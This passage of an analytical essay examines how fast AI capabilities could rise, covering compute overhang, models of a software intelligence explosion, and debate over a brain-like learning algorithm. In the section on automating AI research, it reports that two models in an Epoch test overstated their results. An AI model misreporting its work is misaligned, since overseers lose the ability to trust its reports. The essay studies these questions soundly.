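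An agent on a long task therefore occupies about as much hardware as the middle estimate for a brain, while writing perhaps ten times as fast as a person speaks. This is much less wasteful than the objection assumes. But one agent may not replace one person. If it took 1,000 such agents to do the work of one good researcher, all the chips in the 2026 total could support the equivalent of 90,000 researchers rather than 90 million.

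Demand from existing agents also reduces the amount of spare hardware. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, and the shortage affects long agent tasks most. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If a human-level program appeared, its owner would have to outbid everyone else for chips. In the discussion of his essay, Cannell estimated that renting the hardware for one human-level agent would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year, but added that prices would rise sharply until factories could make more chips.

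A leading developer could still gain a lot of compute by taking over hardware from others. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. But the amount a leading developer could gain this way, relative to what it already has, is shrinking. In one Epoch illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together go from a fifth of the world's AI compute to about 80% within five years, because their compute quadruples every year while the total triples.

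The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully fit either side's account. Large companies build the best systems, as the objection predicts, but they run many copies of each system from the start. When a more efficient model comes out, they run it on chips that already ran the old one. Developers are therefore using up the overhang gradually, which leaves less for one sudden insight to release. An insight as large as the one Byrnes expects would still release a lot, because current agents use at least as much hardware as a gaming PC has, and often more than ten times as much.

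### Does delay make the overhang bigger?

Some people argue that the overhang is a reason to build advanced AI soon. The stock of chips grows every year, so an algorithm that arrives later will start with more hardware. It could then spread faster and among more owners, who would find it harder to agree on rules. Byrnes cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because the compute overhang would be smaller.

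At the current hardware growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a two-year delay would multiply the number of minds the hardware could run by almost 7. An overhead factor of 10 is equivalent to about 2.4 years of hardware growth, and a factor of 100 to about 4.8 years.

Byrnes answers that this argument comes too late, because existing chips already suffice. In 2023 he pointed out that anyone could rent eight A100 chips for less than 10 dollars an hour. He argued that being able to create any number of von Neumanns at that price would transform the world, even if hardware never improved again and he had underestimated a mind's computing needs tenfold. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects that enough chips will exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level minds when the new algorithm arrives.

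Whether he is right depends on $C_{\text{mind}}$. At $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, today's chips could run 900 million minds, and two more years of chip sales would raise that to 6 billion, but it is hard to see what 6 billion could do in the first months that 900 million couldn't. If the first human-level system instead needs $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, the same two years would raise the number of copies from 9,000 to about 60,000, which could matter a lot for how fast AI research goes. The case against delay therefore gets weaker as the overhang grows, and is weakest if human-level minds need as little compute as premise 3 claims.

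The case also assumes that chip sales would continue as before. Companies buy many of their chips to train and run better models, so a long pause could weaken their reason to invest. A pause that also restricted chip production would slow the growth in sales directly. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026 and saw no guarantee that spending would keep growing so rapidly.

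Byrnes would much prefer human-level AI to come later, because he thinks researchers need the time to make it safe, but he doubts that limits on large data centres would delay it. If the crucial work happens on small machines, those limits wouldn't restrict it. Once the algorithm was known, he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train their own human-level AI.

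## What the headroom implies for the speed of takeoff

Premise 5 is that AI capabilities will rise very fast once someone finds the key algorithmic insight. That requires a lot of headroom, but headroom only limits how far software can improve. A field with ten orders of magnitude left to gain could still take a century to gain them, because the pace depends on how hard each improvement is to find and how much effort goes into finding it.

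Forecasters describe two ways AI progress could become very fast. AI could take over AI research and improve its own software in a loop, which Davidson and Houlden call a *software intelligence explosion*. Or researchers could discover an algorithm so much better than today's that it needs hardly any further work to surpass people.

### A model of AI improving AI

Forethought's simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's hardware stays fixed and only its software improves. Leaving out constants, the equations are

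$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad I = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = S$$

$S$ is the level of software, which doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The research input $I$ combines labour ($L$) with compute for experiments ($C$), and $\alpha$ is labour's share. Because AI does all the research, labour grows in step with software, so each software improvement adds labour for finding the next. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find.

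It follows that each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

$$2^{\,p(1/r-1)}, \qquad p=\lambda\alpha, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

The returns to software research, $r$, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With the median values, $p = 0.3$ and $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If $r$ never changed, software would improve without limit in a finite time. The model prevents this by lowering $r$ by the same amount after every doubling, so it reaches zero at the effective limits.

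Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automation makes it improve 8 times as fast, so a doubling takes about 11 days. They chose 8 cautiously from a range of 2 to 32. Five researchers' answers in an earlier survey imply a speed-up of about 10 times for software, or 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. The model's equations give 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold and having them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold.

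The best data on $r$ come from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then lower it, partly because compute for experiments would no longer be growing. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, from which they estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

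The last main input is the distance to the effective limits, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, with a median of 11.

They ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
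|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Progress in those years came from both hardware and software, and the paper attributes half of it to software, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements. In reality, hardware would keep growing too. In the comments on the Forethought paper, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make the explosion two to three times as fast but add little to its eventual size, because progress slows quickly once $r$ falls below 1.

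### When more headroom matters

Once software has covered a fraction $x$ of the distance to its limits, the model's returns have fallen to $r(1-x)$. Progress therefore accelerates only while

$$x < 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

Progress accelerates for the first sixth of the distance to the limits if $r$ starts at 1.2, and for the first 72% if it starts at 3.6. If $r$ starts below 1, progress slows from the beginning, however far away the limits are.

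We can see how much headroom matters by running the median case again with different limits. The paper's notes put recent software progress at four doublings a year, which is half of all progress, so a full year of progress is worth eight doublings and 11 years are worth 88. (One footnote could be read as giving 44, but then no run could reach ten years of progress, and 18% of them do.) With the initial speed-up at 8 and $p$ at 0.3, the first year brings this many years' worth of progress:

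| Starting returns ($r$) | Limits 3 years away | Limits 11 years away | Limits 13 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 11 | 13 |

In the median case, two more orders of magnitude of headroom add less than a tenth to the first year's progress. The pace peaks only about a third above its starting level, so most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. The second year brings 1.4 years' worth of progress with the limits 11 years away. Extra headroom matters a lot when returns are high, because software then reaches its limits within about a year. It also matters when the limits are close, because 3 orders of magnitude of headroom leave little to gain even with excellent returns.

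Davidson found the same pattern when he reran the full simulation, allowing up to 16 orders of magnitude of gains beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

The model therefore gives little support to the version of premise 5 that relies on unreliable neurons. An overhead factor of 10 would put the limits only one order of magnitude further away, which at median returns adds about 0.2 years' worth of progress to the first year. A single insight also couldn't produce this saving all at once, because AI already runs on chips that almost never fail.

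A better algorithm could matter more if it arrived on the day a company automated its research. If it let the company run ten times as many AI researchers that day, the pace would rise by a factor of $10^{0.3}$, or about 2, which is a much bigger effect than moving the limits would have.

All of this assumes that $r$ falls steadily. Returns could instead stay high until software is almost at its limits, and one reader who reran the model with that assumption got a 33% chance of ten years' progress in one year. Davidson thinks the model may err in the other direction, and sees a good chance that $r$ would drop below 1 within ten orders of magnitude of progress.

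### The case for very little room

Cannell expects much less headroom than Davidson and Houlden do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he writes that he has found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement "here or there", but that AI seems to need much of it just to become powerful. If so, developers would use up most of the gains before takeoff began. One commenter on the essay expected 1 to 3 orders of magnitude from software, spread over 6 to 12 months. With limits 3 years away, the table gives 2.4 years' worth of progress in the first year at median returns, so progress could accelerate noticeably even with this little headroom.

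Cannell's main evidence is that evolution has tested circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar designs in distantly related animals. AI researchers then rediscovered much the same designs in neural networks. A design that improved on these by many orders of magnitude in one step would have to be isolated and very hard to find, and every year of smooth progress makes it less likely that one exists.

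He doesn't count AlphaZero as an exception, because Go is so simple that a small network can learn nearly everything worth knowing about it, and most of a player's brain adds little. The real world is far more complicated, and larger networks keep doing better there. Human geniuses don't change his mind either. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as capable as John von Neumann, which suggests to him that the capability of the brain's design levels off near the top of the human range.

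These arguments are strongest as reasons to doubt that cells could make a better brain. Distantly related animals may have similar brains because they all have to build them from slow neurons that learn locally, and chips don't have that restriction. Most of the 100 billion people also never had the chance to learn science. Still, Cannell gives a good reason not to assume that the gains on Davidson and Houlden's list will be easy to get.

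His other argument is that self-improvement takes time because each new version needs a training run. In 2023 he assumed that the world had a million high-end graphics chips, with a combined speed of $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. They would need 28 hours for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the top of his range for human-level AI. At the estimated $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s of all AI chips in 2026, the same run would take about 20 minutes, or three hours for a company with a tenth of them. No company can use every chip at full speed on one run, but these estimates no longer rule out a takeoff within weeks.

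Cannell also listed signs that would make him expect a faster takeoff, including human-level AI needing only the low end of his compute range, breakthroughs in training across scattered computers, and chips becoming much easier to buy or rent at short notice. Rental prices rose in 2026, which suggests that spare chips have become harder to get.

### Waiting for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If a company has 900 times as much research labour and the same number of chips, each unit of labour has 1/900 as much compute as before. Critics of the idea of a software intelligence explosion think this would slow progress. Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

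The disagreement is about how well labour can replace compute. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, enough labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 900 times the labour raises the research input by $\sqrt{900}$, or 30 times. Suppose instead that labour and compute are harder to substitute, for example

$$I = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}$$

If labour and compute both start at 1, raising labour alone to 900 increases the research input only to about 2, and adding more labour can't raise it above 2. In that case, even enormous headroom would not produce a fast takeoff on fixed hardware, because researchers couldn't run the experiments needed to use it.

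The limited evidence is closer to the paper's equation. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. With the paper's median values, the equation gives a 50% slowdown. But a tenfold cut is much smaller than a 900-fold one, and the researchers could only guess at the effects of a shortage they had never worked under.

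Davidson and Houlden also argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so developers haven't been able to do many more of them, yet software has still improved. This suggests that progress doesn't require ever more full-sized experiments, but it doesn't show that a company could make 8 times as much progress from the same number. Kaplan, whose company has the most direct experience of the problem, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

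### How algorithmic gains have arrived

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Even if the brain's overhead factor were 10 and AI could somehow avoid all of that overhead, the gain would equal only about 15 months of ordinary progress at that rate.

Yearly averages can obscure sudden jumps, though, and a few innovations account for most of the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models one by one to measure each one's contribution. Together with others described in the literature, these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year.

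Most of the missing gain came from one change, the replacement of an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this, they could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold for the largest runs.

This history partly supports premise 5, since one idea was worth more than all the others combined. But the idea didn't cause a sudden leap, because its full value appeared only as developers spent years building larger clusters. An equally good idea might produce its gains faster today, when the clusters already exist. However, a company with fixed hardware couldn't get more out of an old idea by making its runs larger. Estimates of $r$ from years when compute was growing may therefore be too high for a software intelligence explosion.

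Another uncertainty is how much of past progress came from software. Davidson and Houlden assume half, while Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If the share is three-quarters, an eightfold speed-up in software raises overall progress to 6 times its normal rate instead of 4.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

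If software used to supply half of the progress and hardware contributed as much as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. That threefold increase is already within Davidson and Houlden's range for complete automation, even though Anthropic still employs human researchers. But some of the speed-up may come from the company's rapidly growing supply of chips, and AI improves most easily on well-specified tasks.

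An early acceleration doesn't necessarily make the later one larger, because AI systems that help today also find the easiest improvements, leaving fewer easy ones for fully automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden also simulated this gradual build-up and reached the same broad conclusion, that three years of progress in one year is likely but ten years of progress is not.

Current models are much weaker at coming up with new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

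METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. A company can move much faster if AI writes its code and runs its experiments while people choose the ideas. But the feedback loop in the model is complete only when AI does all the work. Until then, human judgement limits the pace, and the human part holds up the rest more as it shrinks.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the remaining gap to close soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so it is an interpretation of evidence like METR's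 rather than independent support for that evidence.

### A takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. He thinks someone will work out the cortex's learning algorithm. As evidence that this algorithm is simple, he points out that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and that the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

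He guesses that once an algorithm like this does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it superintelligent. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of research in two years, which is also the longest he expects this stage to last. At the short end, a single training run could take the system from unimpressive to superhuman within a week. He says *AI 2027* assumes that the same step takes millions of person-years.

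Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a formula that makes the difference clear:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Davidson and Houlden's model, recalcitrance is high and rising, but automated research can make optimization power grow even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance would be low with the right algorithm, so that a small team of people could cause a sharp takeoff without help from AI, and that self-improvement would only shorten the end of the takeoff.

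He bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model can easily get close to human ability by imitating what people wrote, but it is hard to push far beyond that level. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. Any flaw that could stop it above human level would therefore probably have stopped it much earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. By the time anyone noticed such a system, most of the difficult research would be over.

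### Would a weaker version come first?

Several readers replied that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. One critic thinks the first brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain to match top experts. He expects developers to build them on huge clusters and combine them with language models long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, and doesn't think this depends much on whether language models are the right approach.

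His estimate fits the measured rates of progress well. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take almost four years. If automated research made software improve 8 times as fast, it would take about six months. Byrnes's much shorter timeline requires the gap to be small or to close through a few easy fixes. He thinks it could close easily, because neuroscientists have written 100,000 papers that developers could search for the brain's remaining tricks.

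The critic also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that Go programs like it needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. Getting that much more compute would take a while if the first human-level system already filled a giant data centre. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming chip is enough to train it, a few hundred such chips would be easy to find, and the objection would be much weaker.

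Another commenter pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many separate innovations, and AI could gain from them one at a time. A third reader replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may not get it to run until the last part is in place. This is a fair answer, but AI developers can do more than copy the brain. They can add a half-finished idea from neuroscience to a language model and sell the result if it helps.

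Byrnes doubts that such hybrids would be much better than language models. He argues that if Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would understand less. But a hybrid wouldn't have to repeat the human text it learns from. Alice could also use what she hears to predict what Bob will say, and Byrnes agrees that this helps. Companies will certainly try to build a hybrid because it would be so profitable if it worked. That makes a gradual transition more likely than Byrnes allows, although a sharp one is still possible.

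### What language models achieved in 2026

Byrnes's scenario requires that language models don't reach superintelligence first. In 2025 he said they would never, for example, start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" but kept the view behind it. Language models may keep improving at some things for years, as chess engines do, while remaining bad at others that matter more.

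In 2026, AI systems improved at some of the things they had been bad at. *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) by Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). These projects are much smaller than running a company, but companies do pay for this kind of work.

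Mathematics has changed even more. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards. It was proved with AI in November 2026. Earlier that year, an AI model called Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But a proof is easier to check than a new learning algorithm, whose value may appear only after expensive experiments. In Epoch's test, AI was still far from inventing good training methods.

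Byrnes's best remaining argument is about *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring lasting new skills from experience. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that a model can't pick up this ability by imitating people. He leaves open whether developers could supply it with a program that repeatedly collects new data and retrains the model. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If developers find one, the case for needing a new algorithm becomes much weaker.

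Language models might also discover the algorithm that replaces them. Byrnes doubts it, since he expects them to stay worse than people at this kind of research, but he says his argument would change little if they did. Takeoff could be much faster in that case, because the company running the models would already have automated researchers and a large stock of chips, and could begin improving the new algorithm on a huge scale the same day.
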